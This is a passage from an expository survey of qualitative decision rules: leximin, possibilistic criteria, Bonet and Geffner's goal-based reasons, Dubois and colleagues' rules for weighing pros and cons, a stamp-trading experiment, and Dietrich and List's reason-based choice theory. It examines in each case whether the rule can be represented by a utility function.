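Despite this result, the minimum rule itself cannot be written as an expected utility. Suppose the two states are rain and sunshine. Under the minimum rule, getting the medium outcome in both states is exactly as good as getting the good outcome in rain and the medium one in sunshine. Expected utility can match this tie only if rain has probability 0 or the good and medium outcomes have the same utility. Their utilities must differ, because the minimum rule strictly prefers the good outcome in both states to the medium outcome in both, so rain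 must have probability 0. Swapping the states shows that sunshine must also have probability 0, which is impossible because the two probabilities must add up to 1.

An agent that follows the minimum rule therefore has an ordinal utility function but does not maximise expected utility. To do so, it must adopt preferences that its rule did not give it, and dominance justifies only some of them. For example, the minimum rule is indifferent between an option that is good in rain and bad in sunshine and one that is bad in rain and medium in sunshine. Leximin prefers the option with the good outcome, although neither dominates the other.

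The refinement is not unique either. With the utilities 0, −1 and −3, probabilities of 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for sunshine also keep every strict preference of the minimum rule, but they break some ties that leximin leaves in place. One is the tie between getting the good outcome in rain and the bad one in sunshine, and getting the reverse.

Leximin gets its equal probabilities from counting states, so it depends on how finely the agent describes the world. Suppose a museum is good in rain and medium in sunshine, and a beach is medium in rain and good in sunshine. Leximin ranks them equally. Now suppose the agent distinguishes light rain from heavy rain and considers each as plausible as sunshine. The museum then has two good outcomes and one medium, and the beach has one good and two medium, so leximin ranks the museum higher. In effect, the probability of rain has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, although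 the agent has learned nothing about the weather. The minimum rule still ranks the two equally.

### States that are not equally plausible

For each state, the full pessimistic criterion takes the higher of two levels, the state's value and the reverse of its plausibility. It then scores an option by the minimum of these results over all states. The refinement replaces both the maximum and the minimum with lexicographic comparisons. It compares two states by each state's higher level and breaks ties by the lower one. It then compares options by their worst states, then their second-worst, and so on. The optimistic criterion has a matching refinement that starts with the best states.

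To express these refinements as expected utilities, every level on the scale needs a number. For two states and the scale from 0 to 5, a formula given by Couceiro and colleagues yields these numbers:

| Level | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 1/3 | 1/27 | 1/2187 | 1/3¹⁵ | 0 |

The square of each number is three times the next number down (apart from the final step to 0). This spacing is needed because expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities. A state where plausibility and value are both at level 3 or higher adds at least 1/27 × 1/27 = 3/2187 to an option's expected utility. If a rival option has plausibility or value at level 2 or lower in each of its two states, each state adds at most 1/2187, or 2/2187 in total. A single state at a higher level therefore outweighs both states at lower levels, as the optimistic criterion requires.

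In the umbrella example, rain has plausibility 5 and a dry day has plausibility 4, which correspond to the numbers 1 and 1/3. Dividing each number by their total gives probabilities of 3/4 for rain and 1/4 for a dry day. Taking the umbrella has value 3 in both states. Leaving it at home has value 0 in rain and 5 on a dry day.

The optimist uses the numbers in the table as utilities. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 1/27 and leaving it has 1/4, so the optimist leaves it. The pessimist's utility for a level is 1 minus the table's number for the reversed level. The value 3 reverses to 2, so taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 1 − 1/2187. Leaving it still has an expected utility of 1/4, so the pessimist takes it. Both decisions match the original criteria.

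In this translation, the optimist and the pessimist have the same probabilities and differ only in their utilities. The optimist's utilities rise most steeply near the top of the scale, like a risk-seeker's, and the pessimist's rise most steeply near the bottom, like a risk-averse person's. The refined pessimist also prefers the better of the two trips however good or bad a cancellation would be, because expected utility satisfies the sure-thing principle.

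Couceiro and colleagues consider these numbers meaningless except as a way of producing the ranking. The pessimist's utilities of 2/3 for level 1 and 26/27 for level 2 do not measure how much the agent likes anything, and they would change if there were three states instead of two. Fargier and Sabbadin similarly describe their expected utilities as qualitative, because an agent can reach the same decisions using only minimum, maximum and a reversal of the scale.

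The theorem also uses a special kind of probability distribution, called big-stepped. *A Unified Framework for Order-of-Magnitude Confidence Relations* (Dubois and Fargier, 2012) defines a distribution as big-stepped if each state is more probable than all the less probable states together. Equal probabilities satisfy this definition trivially, because no state is less probable than another. But chances of 40%, 30% and 30% for three horses do not, because the two outsiders together are more likely to win than the favourite. The theorem therefore connects the refined criteria only to a narrow class of expected utility maximisers.

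### Decisions in several steps

Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues (2016), in *Lexicographic Refinements in Possibilistic Decision Trees*, extended the approach to plans, which specify what to do at each step depending on what has happened. In their example, a company founder who is rich but unknown starts by advertising, and may then become famous or stay unknown. Two plans differ only in what the founder does after staying unknown. Advertising again leads to an outcome worth 0.5 or 0.7, and investing leads to one worth 0.3 or 0.5. Advertising is clearly better, but the pessimistic and optimistic criteria each score both plans 0.5.

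Applying the refinements above to the final outcomes does not solve the problem, because differences between plans can also disappear when possibilities are combined along a path. Suppose the founder reaches a second decision only with possibility 0.4. One action there makes outcomes worth 0.9 and 0.1 both fully possible. The other differs only in making the 0.9 outcome possible to degree 0.5. An optimist should prefer the first action, but the usual method gives each path the possibility of its least possible step, so the 0.9 outcome has possibility 0.4 under both plans.

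Ben Amor and colleagues therefore keep every possibility along a path, together with the value of the final outcome. Their optimist compares paths by leximin, then compares plans starting with their best paths. The resulting relation is complete and transitive, and it never ranks two plans equally when one dominates the other. Weng, in *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty*, proposed a different refinement, which merges similar paths. Ben Amor and colleagues object that merging brings back the drowning effect and rules out an expected utility representation.

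For their own rule, they convert levels into numbers that shrink extremely fast as the level falls. With two successive decisions and two branches after each, they use 1, 0.2, 0.001, 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻⁹¹ for the levels 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, although 10⁻³⁰ is four times too large by their own condition. The 2016 paper calls such numbers infinitesimal, but ordinary small numbers are enough for any tree of a fixed size. The numbers below 1 have to shrink further as decisions or branches are added, and no positive real number is small enough for all trees, so one set of numbers that works for trees of every size would need true infinitesimals.

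Expected utility with these numbers does not rank plans exactly as the lexicographic rule does, because the numbers at each chance event have to be divided by their total to become probabilities, and the total differs between events. The 2016 paper and its longer version, *Lexicographic refinements in possibilistic decision trees and finite-horizon Markov decision processes* (Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues, 2019), both incorrectly state that the two rankings are identical.

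Suppose action A makes outcomes worth 0.9 and 0.1 both fully possible, while action B makes the 0.9 outcome fully possible and the 0.1 outcome possible only to degree 0.5. The lexicographic optimist finds that the paths to 0.9 tie, compares the paths to 0.1, and prefers A because its bad outcome is *more* possible. But B has the higher expected utility. With the paper's numbers, it is about 0.2 for B and about 0.1 for A, whose good outcome has probability 1/2. Without the division that makes the probabilities sum to 1, the sums would match the lexicographic order, but they would not be expected utilities.

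A weaker result still holds, that expected utility refines the original optimistic criterion for plans if the numbers meet a stricter condition, which the 2019 version supplies. The problem also does not affect a single choice among options that depend on the same states, because the agent then uses the same probabilities for every option.

Ben Amor and colleagues tested the rules on random trees with two to seven successive decisions. At most 82% of the plans that were optimal under an original criterion were also optimal under its refinement, and the share fell as the trees got longer. Plans chosen by expected utility were optimal under the refinement in fewer than 80% of cases. The researchers attribute these mismatches to rounding, which is certainly one cause. With seven decisions, their formula assigns about 10⁻¹²⁵⁷ to the fifth-highest of ten levels, which is far too small for standard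 computer arithmetic. But the differing totals would produce mismatches even with perfect precision.

### Reasons ranked by the importance of goals

All of these calculations go through states or paths. In *Arguing for Decisions*, first presented in 1996, Bonet and Geffner (2013) instead go through the agent's goals and compare the reasons each goal provides. They wanted to describe how people make simple decisions and to enable computer programs to make them the same way.

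The agent classes each relevant condition, such as rain, as likely, plausible or unlikely. It has positive goals to achieve and negative goals to avoid, each with a priority. It also has rules about what its actions lead to, such as that going out without an umbrella in the rain makes it wet. A rule is likely if all its conditions are likely, unlikely if any of them is unlikely, and plausible otherwise. A positive goal provides reasons for actions that bring it about, and a negative goal provides reasons against them. These reasons have three possible strengths:

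- A reason is *strong* if a likely rule connects the action to the goal and no conflicting rule of equal or higher priority is likely or plausible.
- A reason is *weak* if it is not strong, but a likely or plausible rule connects the action to the goal and no conflicting rule of higher priority is likely.
- Otherwise the reason is *empty*.

One action is better than another if some goal favours it and no goal of equal or higher priority favours the other action, so the comparison is lexicographic. This procedure never compares certainty with priority, so unlike Amgoud and Prade's method, it does not require them to share a scale.

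Bonet and Geffner illustrate the procedure with a person deciding whether to go out for a newspaper when rain is plausible. Getting the newspaper has priority 3, not getting wet has priority 2, and not carrying an umbrella has priority 1. In the table, +1 means the action is likely to satisfy the goal, −1 means it is likely not to, and 0 means either result is plausible.

| Action | Newspaper | Not getting wet | Not carrying |
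|---|---|---|---|
| Go without umbrella | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Go with umbrella | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Stay at home | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The newspaper rules out staying at home, and the risk of getting wet then rules out going without the umbrella. If rain were unlikely, the 0 would become +1, and the person would leave the umbrella behind to avoid carrying it.

When no two goals have the same priority, these preferences have an ordinal utility function. In this example, multiplying the three columns by 9, 3 and 1 and adding the results gives 10 for going without the umbrella, 11 for going with it and −5 for staying at home. The weights are big-stepped, so no combination of less important goals can outweigh a more important one.

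Bonet and Geffner also derive their procedure from expected utility. They assume that the utility of an outcome is the sum of the utilities of the goals that are true in it, with positive numbers for positive goals and negative numbers for negative ones. The expected utility of an action A is then

EU(A) = the sum, over all goals x, of U(x) × P(x given A).

They then simplify by ignoring terms with much smaller probabilities and treating the utility of a goal as negligible next to that of any higher-priority goal. This leaves a lexicographic comparison of goals that uses only three levels of likelihood.

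Under this derivation, the procedure approximates expected utility but is not itself an expected utility. Suppose someone only wants a newspaper. The first shop has one if it is open. The second has one if the first shop is open and it is raining, and the third has one if the first shop is open and it is not raining. It is merely plausible that the first shop is open and merely plausible that it is closed, and the same is true of rain and no rain. There is therefore a weak reason to go to each shop, so all three tie, and each is better than staying at home. For expected utility to reproduce the ties, all three shops must have the same probability of having a newspaper. But the first shop's probability is the sum of the other two, so all three must be 0, and going to a shop would be no better than staying at home.

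Bonet and Geffner's procedure can also miss a certain outcome because it does not combine cases. Suppose a train gets a passenger to work in the rain by one rule and in dry weather by another. The train gets the passenger to work either way, but the procedure treats each rule as only plausible, so it gives the passenger only a weak reason to take the train. Bonet and Geffner prove that the procedure matches their underlying theory only when no rule has a negated condition.

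The most serious problem comes from ignoring unlikely possibilities, as Bonet and Geffner themselves show. In their example, a patient will die without treatment, and the only treatment does not always work and always has side effects such as vomiting and hair loss. Avoiding death is far more important than avoiding side effects. If the treatment can plausibly work, there is a strong reason against doing nothing and only a weak one against the treatment, so the procedure recommends treatment. If the treatment is unlikely to work, the procedure ignores the chance that it will, and death becomes an equally strong reason against both actions. Only the side effects then distinguish the two actions, so the procedure recommends letting the patient die.

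Ordinary expected utility gives a very different answer. If death has a utility of −1000, the side effects have a utility of −1 and the treatment has a 5% chance of working, the expected utility is −951 with treatment and −1000 without it. Treatment is better whenever its chance of working exceeds 0.1%. The two simplifications conflict here because the chance of a cure is small but the value of surviving is huge. Whether their product is negligible depends on the actual numbers, which the procedure has discarded.

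Bonet and Geffner call the recommendation unreasonable and limit their method to simple, everyday decisions. The preference for doing nothing rests on the side effects when the treatment is unlikely to work, but the preference for treatment rests on avoiding death when it is plausible that the treatment will work. The procedure can detect when a small change in one estimate makes such a large difference to which goal determines the preference, but it cannot resolve these cases. Bonet and Geffner suggest that the agent should reconsider the decision when this happens.

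The refined pessimist avoids this mistake only under some descriptions of the outcomes. If death is equally bad with and without side effects, the treatment is never worse than doing nothing and is better if it works, so the refined pessimist chooses it. But if death with side effects is one level worse, the treatment has the worse outcome in the most plausible state. The refined pessimist then also lets the patient die, even though it maximises an expected utility, because its big-stepped numbers make a small difference in a fully plausible state outweigh a small chance of survival.

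## What ranking results from weighing pros against cons?

Amgoud and Prade's pessimist considers only the arguments for each option, and their optimist considers only the arguments against it. Franklin's method needs both, because it cancels pros against cons. In *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features*, first published in 2008, Dubois, Fargier and Bonnefon (2014) study how an agent can weigh pros against cons when it can rank its arguments by strength but cannot put numbers on them.

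In this framework, each argument is either a pro or a con, and it either applies to an option or doesn't. Pros and cons share one scale of strength, so a strong argument on either side can outweigh a weaker one on the other. The levels of the scale are far enough apart that weak arguments are negligible next to a strong one. A follow-up paper, *Qualitative Bipolar Decision Rules*, outlines an extension to arguments that are not all-or-nothing.

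The main example is Luc, who is choosing between two holiday destinations. One has a strong pro, its beautiful scenery, and two strong cons: its high prices and the bad reputation of the airline that flies there. The other is a resort with one strong con, its location in an undemocratic region, and three weak pros: a tennis court, a swimming pool and a disco.

### Six rules and four answers

Dubois and colleagues define six rules for comparing two options a and b:

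- Under *Pareto*, a is at least as good as b if a's strongest pro is at least as strong as b's and a's strongest con is no stronger than b's.
- Under *BiPoss*, short for "bipolar possibility", a con of one option counts as a pro of the other. Option a is at least as good as b if the strongest argument among a's pros and b's cons is at least as strong as the strongest among b's pros and a's cons.
- Under *Impl*, the "implicative" rule, only the highest level of strength found in either option matters. Option a is at least as good as b if, at that level, a has a pro whenever b has one, and b has a con whenever a has one.
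- Under *Discri*, the agent crosses out the arguments that apply to both options and then uses BiPoss.
- Under *BiLexi*, the agent counts pros and cons level by level, from the strongest down, and stops at the first level where the counts differ. An option wins if it has at least as many pros there and no more cons. If it has more of both, there is a gap.
- Under *Lexi*, the agent subtracts the number of cons from the number of pros at each level. The option with the higher result at the first level where the results differ wins.

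| Rule | Complete? | Transitive? | Ignores shared arguments? | Luc's preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | No | Yes | No | Scenery |
| BiPoss | Yes | Only quasi-transitive | No | Tie |
| Impl | No | Yes | No | Scenery |
| Discri | Yes | Only quasi-transitive | Yes | Tie |
| BiLexi | No | Yes | Yes | Gap |
| Lexi | Yes | Yes | Yes | Resort |

Different rules give every possible ranking from Luc's seven arguments. Pareto and Impl rank the scenic destination higher because both destinations have a strong con but only the scenic one has a strong pro. BiPoss gives a tie because there are strong arguments on both sides, and Discri gives the same result because the destinations share no argument. BiLexi makes the destinations incomparable because the scenic one has one more strong pro and also one more strong con. Under Lexi, both have a net score of −1 at the strong level, so the resort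 ranks higher because of its three weak pros.

Discri refines BiPoss, BiLexi refines Discri, and Lexi refines BiLexi, so all three keep every strict preference of BiPoss. Impl also refines BiPoss, but Luc chooses the scenery under Impl and the resort under Lexi. Two rules can therefore keep all of BiPoss's strict preferences and still lead to opposite choices when BiPoss gives a tie.

Dubois and colleagues reject Pareto because of two further examples. In one, Lucy can stay at home or visit her brother's magnificent estate on the Riviera, where her sister-in-law will be mildly annoying. Pareto does not rank the two options, because the visit has both a stronger pro and a stronger con than staying at home. The other five rules all rank the visit higher.

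In the other example, Luka is choosing between two equally expensive gyms. One has an inconvenient location (a medium-strength con) and a squash court (a weak pro). Pareto ranks this gym higher because the strongest con of both gyms is their price, so the location has no effect and only the squash court affects the ranking. BiPoss and Impl give a tie, which is the drowning effect again. Discri, BiLexi and Lexi rank the better-located gym higher.

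### Ties that hide a conflict

BiPoss can compare any two options and never produces a cycle, but its indifference is not transitive. Suppose Luc can take a trip through a remote tropical forest, spend a weekend at a lake, or stay at home. The forest is exceptional, which is a pro of the highest strength, but also dangerous, which is a con of the same strength. The lake has one pro of medium strength, and staying at home has no pros or cons.

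The lake and the forest tie, because the forest's pro and con put an argument of the highest strength on each side. The forest and home tie for the same reason. But the lake beats home, since the lake's pro is the only argument in that comparison. An ordinal utility function would have to give all three options the same number and also give the lake a higher number than home, so no such function exists.

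Discri gives the same three results as BiPoss, because the options share no arguments for it to cross out. Of the other four rules, Pareto, Impl and BiLexi don't rank the forest against either of the other two options, so their rankings are transitive but incomplete. Lexi cancels the forest's pro against its con, so the forest ties with home, the lake beats both, and a utility function can again represent the ranking.

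Dubois and colleagues admit that indifference is the most debatable part of BiPoss, because it includes cases where one would expect a gap. They distinguish indifference from a gap by asking whether it would be acceptable to choose at random, for example by tossing a coin. It would be if the person is indifferent, but in a gap either result would give them a reason for regret.

Discri's indifference is not transitive, even when there are no cons. Suppose one city has a famous cathedral, another has an equally famous museum, and a third has the same cathedral and a nice park. The museum city ties with each of the others, because the museum and the cathedral are equally strong pros. But the third city beats the first, because the cathedral they share cancels out, leaving only the park.

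### Why ignoring shared arguments leads to counting

Dubois and colleagues' first theorem shows that BiPoss is the only complete rule that satisfies a certain set of axioms. Most of these axioms are mild. For example, gaining pros or losing cons never makes an option worse, and single arguments have a complete and transitive ranking. The two that make the rule qualitative concern merging options:

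- If a beats b and c beats d, then an option with all the arguments of a and c beats one with all the arguments of b and d.
- The same holds with "is at least as good as" in place of "beats".

The second of these axioms rules out ranking options by counting their pros. Suppose scenery, a beach and an old town are equally strong pros. A place with only scenery is then at least as good as one with only a beach, and at least as good as one with only an old town. The axiom implies that the place with only scenery is also at least as good as one with both a beach and an old town.

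Someone who ignores shared arguments and has transitive preferences must let two equally strong pros outweigh one, which means counting the arguments at each level of strength. For example, a beach, an old town and scenery might be equally strong pros. An old town is better than nothing, so a beach with an old town is better than a beach alone. A beach alone is exactly as good as scenery alone, so by transitivity the beach with the old town is better than the scenery.

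The requirement to ignore shared arguments, which Dubois and colleagues call preferential independence, fails when arguments interact. For instance, Luc might prefer a place with a pool to a place with a disco, but reverse the preference if both places also have a beach, because he would no longer need the pool. None of the three rules that satisfy the requirement can represent that reversal unless Luc lists "somewhere to swim" as a single argument.

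### Lexi as a weighted sum

By the second theorem, Lexi is the only refinement of BiPoss that is complete and transitive, ignores shared arguments, and keeps the given order of single arguments.

Lexi also has a simple utility function. If there are n arguments in all, each argument at the lowest level gets a weight of n², each at the next level n³, and so on. An option's score is the total weight of its pros minus the total weight of its cons. Luc has seven arguments, so a weak argument weighs 7² = 49 and a strong one weighs 7³ = 343:

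- Scenic destination: 343 − 2 × 343 = −343
- Resort: 3 × 49 − 343 = −196

The resort has the higher score, as Lexi requires. These weights are big-stepped, like the utilities in the previous section. If one of the seven arguments is strong, at most six can be weak, and six weak arguments together weigh only 294.

If an agent's pros and cons give it complete and transitive preferences, that already guarantees a utility function here, and independence affects the function's form. Under Lexi, each argument adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whatever other arguments apply, so the function is a version of Franklin's algebra with the weights filled in. However, Franklin also let one pro balance two cons, which Lexi never does when all three have the same strength or when the pro is stronger.

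The theorem's other conditions matter as well. Ranking options by their number of pros minus their number of cons, regardless of strength, gives a complete, transitive and independent order. But this order places four weak pros above one strong pro, so it does not refine BiPoss.

Without independence, an agent can have a utility function without counting anything. Couceiro and colleagues describe an operation that combines two levels by keeping the stronger one, except that a pro and a con of equal strength cancel to 0. The order of combination can change the result. With pros of strength 3 and 2 and a con of strength 3, combining the pros first gives 3, which the con cancels to 0. Cancelling the pro of strength 3 against the con first leaves 2.

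Suppose the agent combines each option's strongest pro and strongest con into a single score on an ordered scale. By the earlier lemma, the resulting preferences are complete and transitive. They also keep every strict preference of BiPoss. Luc's scenic destination scores 0, because it has a strong pro and a strong con. The resort gets a negative score, because its strongest con is stronger than its strongest pro. An agent using this rule chooses the scenic destination, and an agent using Lexi chooses the resort. Both agents have utility functions and the same arguments, so coherence alone does not determine what Luc should do.

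### A missing condition and a faulty formula

The second theorem needs one more condition, which its statement omits. Keeping the order of single arguments determines how each argument compares with every other and with having no arguments, but not whether a strong pro makes up for a strong con when both apply to the same option.

Two rules other than Lexi meet all the stated conditions. Both go through the levels from the top, but at each level one compares the number of pros first and the other compares the number of cons first. Luc prefers the scenic destination under the pros-first rule because it has the only strong pro, but he prefers the resort under the cons-first rule because it has fewer strong cons. Dubois and colleagues assume in their proof that a pro and a con of equal strength are together exactly as good as nothing, but they never derive this from the stated conditions. Adding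 it as a condition excludes both rules and makes the theorem correct.

These two rules also help to correct the formula for BiLexi. Dubois and colleagues state that BiLexi, like Lexi, can use the weighted sums, but compares the totals for pros and cons separately. The printed formula mixes up the symbols for pros and cons, and fixing them is not enough. Luka's gym with the squash court has higher totals for both pros and cons than the other gym, so the corrected formula would not rank the two. But BiLexi, by its definition, prefers the other gym, because location is the strongest argument that separates them.

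A formula that works is that a is at least as good as b under BiLexi exactly when the pros-first and cons-first rules both rank it at least as high. In Luc's case, each rule can use a weighted sum:

| Rule | Strong pro | Strong con | Weak pro | Weak con | Scenery | Resort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pros first | 1000 | −100 | 10 | −1 | 800 | −70 |
| Cons first | 100 | −1000 | 1 | −10 | −1900 | −997 |

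The two sums rank the destinations in opposite orders, so BiLexi ranks neither above the other. It can therefore be represented by a pair of utility functions, but not by a single one.

### Prospect theory and Take the Best

Dubois and colleagues relate their rules to two psychological theories. One is Cumulative Prospect Theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. It assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and that losses matter more to them than equal gains. In the form Dubois and colleagues use, the theory assigns one number to an option's pros as a group and another to its cons, then ranks options by the difference.

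Lexi is the special case of Cumulative Prospect Theory in which the numbers are the big-stepped sums above. *Qualitative Heuristics for Balancing the Pros and Cons* (Bonnefon, Dubois and colleagues, 2008) calls Lexi a generalisation of the theory, which is backwards, because the theory also allows several weak arguments to outweigh a strong one and Lexi does not.

BiPoss has a similar form. Under Cumulative Prospect Theory, a is at least as good as b if

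value of a's pros + value of b's cons ≥ value of b's pros + value of a's cons.

BiPoss replaces each sum with a maximum, and each value with the strength of the strongest argument in the group. This is why it has no utility function. With sums, the agent can subtract the values of the cons from both sides to get a separate score for each option. Subtraction cannot undo a maximum, so the arguments for the two options can't be separated into scores this way.

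A reference point adds information that ordinary utility lacks. Couceiro and colleagues point out that the zero of a utility function has no special meaning in classical utility theory. But in Lexi's sum, zero is the score of an option with no pros or cons. Both of Luc's destinations score below zero, so if staying at home is neutral, he should stay at home. A utility function can represent this too, but only if staying at home is one of the options it ranks.

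The other theory concerns Take the Best, a rule of thumb that Gigerenzer and Goldstein proposed in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996) for inferences such as which of two cities is larger. The person goes through a list of yes-or-no cues, from most to least reliable, and decides by the first one that distinguishes the two objects. According to Bonnefon and colleagues, researchers have generally found that this rule does quite well compared with sophisticated regression models.

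Dubois and colleagues treat Take the Best as a way of weighing pros and cons by giving every argument a different strength and counting the lack of a pro as an equally strong con. Discri, BiLexi and Lexi then give the same answers as Take the Best. Unlike Take the Best, they also work when several arguments have the same strength.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein's Take the Best algorithm chooses between options using the first cue that distinguishes them. With three known cues in a fixed order, it makes the same choices as adding up all three with weights of 4, 2 and 1, so a person using either method has the same preferences. Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that algorithms like theirs violate basic principles of classical rationality because they neither look up nor combine all the information, but these violations concern how a person reaches a decision.

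### An experiment with stamps

Bonnefon and Fargier, in *Comparing sets of positive and negative arguments*, tested how well such rules predict people's choices. They asked 62 adults to make 33 choices about trading stamps from a fictional country. Receiving a stamp was a pro and giving one away was a con. There were four rare stamps, which collectors treasured, and four common ones, so the arguments had two levels of strength.

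Participants could choose either option, say they were indifferent and would accept a random choice, or say they were unable to decide and would not accept one. The last answer corresponds to a gap. Bonnefon and Fargier tested the six rules above and a seventh, which crosses out shared arguments and then applies Impl. The table shows the average percentage of answers that each rule predicted correctly, first for all 33 choices and then only for those where the rule gives a strict preference.

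| Rule | All choices | Strict preferences only |
|---|---|---|
| BiPoss | 13% | 83% |
| Impl | 23% | 57% |
| Pareto | 31% | 53% |
| Discri | 32% | 83% |
| Impl without shared arguments | 39% | 70% |
| BiLexi | 64% | 82% |
| Lexi | 77% | 79% |

Lexi was the best predictor for each of the 62 participants, and BiLexi was always second. BiPoss did well when it gave a strict preference, but it gave one in only four of the choices. Otherwise it predicted indifference, an answer participants rarely gave.

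When arguments were equally strong, people mostly counted them. For example, everybody preferred receiving a rare stamp and a common one to receiving a different rare stamp alone. Discri wrongly predicts indifference, because the two rare stamps are different arguments and it cannot cancel them. The design may have encouraged counting, though, since participants had no information that distinguished one rare stamp from another.

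Most participants also treated rare stamps as far more important than common ones. Given the choice, 90% took one rare stamp over four common ones, and 80% would rather give away four common stamps than one rare one. This only partly supports big-stepped weights, because 10% to 20% of participants preferred the four common stamps, and nobody had to choose between one rare stamp and 40 common ones.

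Bonnefon and colleagues, who report the same experiment in more detail, also tested Tallying, which counts pros and cons but ignores their strength. It did poorly. In one choice, participants could give away one rare stamp, or give away two rare stamps and receive four common ones. Tallying scores the first option −1 and the second +2, but 86% of participants preferred the first.

Lexi's advantage over BiLexi comes entirely from nine choices where BiLexi cannot rank the options. One of them closely matches Luc's problem. Participants could receive one rare stamp and give away two rare ones, or receive four common stamps and give away one rare one. 45% chose the four common stamps, as Lexi predicts, and another 45% could not decide, as BiLexi predicts. Only 7% chose the rare stamp, as Pareto and Impl predict, and 3% were indifferent.

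Bonnefon and Fargier state that Lexi's prediction was the most common answer in all nine of these choices. Their own figures show otherwise, because the two answers were equally common in the choice that resembles Luc's, and Lexi's prediction came second in another. The figures also give BiLexi some support. On average, about 18% of participants were unable to decide in the nine choices where BiLexi leaves a gap, compared with about 6% in the others. (The percentages for individual choices may come from only part of the sample. Many of them are 7%, which is about two people out of 29 but not a whole number of people out of 62.)

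Lexi did worst on the exchange of one rare stamp for another. It predicts that people will be indifferent between this exchange and doing nothing, but only 35% were. Another 34% preferred to do nothing, 28% were unable to decide and 3% preferred the exchange. When the alternative was to give away a common stamp for nothing, 45% chose that and 38% chose the exchange.

Bonnefon and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may value a stamp more once they own it (the endowment effect). This would apply to trading goods but not to other pros and cons, such as a film's director and its bad reviews. Alternatively, people may have a general negativity bias that makes strong cons weigh more than equally strong pros. The psychologists who proposed this bias also expect a weak pro to weigh slightly more than a weak con.

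Bonnefon and colleagues say their data cannot test the prediction about weak arguments, because no choice set weak pros directly against weak cons. But two of the choices provide indirect evidence. When the exchange of rare stamps came with an extra common stamp, 73% preferred it to doing nothing. Since 45% would rather lose a common stamp than make the exchange without the extra one, at least 18% must have given both answers. If these people attach a fixed weight to each kind of gain and loss, the exchange alone is a net loss that matters less to them than gaining a common stamp but more than losing one. Gaining a common stamp therefore matters more to them than losing one.

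Such people do not follow Lexi, because a pro and a con of equal strength do not cancel for them. But if their weights are fixed, their preferences still come from adding pros and subtracting cons, so they have a utility function.

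## Do theories of weighing reasons contain a utility function?

The rules in the previous sections start from a fixed list of arguments. In practice the list changes, sometimes even when the agent's beliefs do not. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) builds a theory of preferences around such changes. Its agent always weighs reasons the same way, but different reasons matter to it at different times. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2013) gives the example of someone who once cared whether food tasted rich but, after having gallstones, judges it by whether it is healthy.

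In this theory, a reason is a property that some options have and others lack, such as being healthy. A reason is *active* if it helps form the agent's preferences at the time. (Dietrich and List call such reasons "motivating" or "motivationally salient".) The agent also has a *weighing relation*, which ranks combinations of reasons. Between two options, the agent prefers the one whose combination of active reasons ranks higher.

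Dietrich and List illustrate this with four cakes and two possible reasons, that a cake is sweet and that it is healthy. The weighing relation puts both reasons together first, then health alone, then sweetness alone, then neither. Giving health a weight of 2 and sweetness a weight of 1 reproduces this order, and adding up the active weights gives a utility for each cake:

| Active reasons | Sweet and healthy | Healthy only | Sweet only | Neither |
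|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Health | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweetness | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a utility function for one set of active reasons. But no single utility function on cakes fits all four rows, because the agent prefers the healthy-only cake to the sweet-only one when both reasons are active, and prefers the sweet-only cake when sweetness is the only active reason.

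### One weighing relation for many rankings

Dietrich and List assume that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive as long as the active reasons stay the same. With finitely many options, each set of active reasons therefore has its own utility function, by assumption. What Dietrich and List prove is that a single weighing relation lies behind all these rankings if and only if the agent satisfies two axioms:

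- If exactly the same active reasons are true of two options, the agent is indifferent between them.
- If more reasons become active, but none of them is true of either option, the agent's preference between the two options does not change.

The proof derives the weighing relation from the agent's preferences. To rank health alone against sweetness alone, it uses any two options and any set of active reasons for which health is the only active reason true of one option and sweetness the only one true of the other. It then ranks the two reasons as the agent ranks the options. The result is the same whichever such options and active reasons are used. To show this for two pairs of options under different sets of active reasons, the proof keeps only the reasons active in both cases. By the second axiom, dropping the others changes neither preference, because none of them is true of the options.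 The two pairs now have the same active reasons, so by the first axiom they are interchangeable, and the agent must rank them the same way.

This argument also assumes that if two sets of reasons can each be active, the reasons they share can be active on their own. Dietrich and List show that the theorem fails without this assumption. An agent could then satisfy both axioms and still treat a property as better than nothing when it is active alongside a second reason, but worse than nothing when it is active alongside a third.

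The second axiom looks easy to violate. Suppose a diner prefers McDonald's to a vegan restaurant, and neither serves wine. Then the serving of Bordeaux at dinner becomes an active reason, and the diner starts to take food more seriously and comes to prefer the vegan restaurant. Dietrich and List reply that a second reason must have become active along with the wine, namely that the food is sophisticated, and this is true of the vegan restaurant. The reply is plausible here, but a similar one is available for almost any counterexample, so the axiom has little content until someone specifies independently which reasons are active.

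### When the weighing relation has a cycle

Although every ranking it produces is transitive, the weighing relation itself need not be. Dietrich and List show this with three cars, each of which has two of three properties. The Hummer is fast and big, the Beetle is fast and environmentally friendly, and the Hybrid is big and environmentally friendly. The agent might have these preferences:

| Active reasons | Ranking |
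|---|---|
| Fast, big | Hummer, Beetle, Hybrid |
| Big, friendly | Hybrid, Hummer, Beetle |
| Fast, friendly | Beetle, Hybrid, Hummer |
| All three | All tie |

In the first row, only speed counts for the Beetle and only size for the Hybrid, so speed alone ranks above size alone. By the same reasoning, size ranks above friendliness in the second row, and friendliness ranks above speed in the third. The weighing relation therefore has a cycle, even though the ranking in each row has its own utility function.

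The cycle is possible because no car on the market has exactly one of the properties. If the agent could also consider a Ferrari that is only fast, an old van that is only big and a small Prius that is only environmentally friendly, then with all three reasons active it would have to rank speed, size and friendliness in a single transitive order. In general, Dietrich and List prove that the weighing relation can be complete and transitive if, for every combination of reasons that can be true together, some option has exactly those reasons and no others. They call this condition weak independence. (The proof also needs some state in which all the reasons it compares are active together.)

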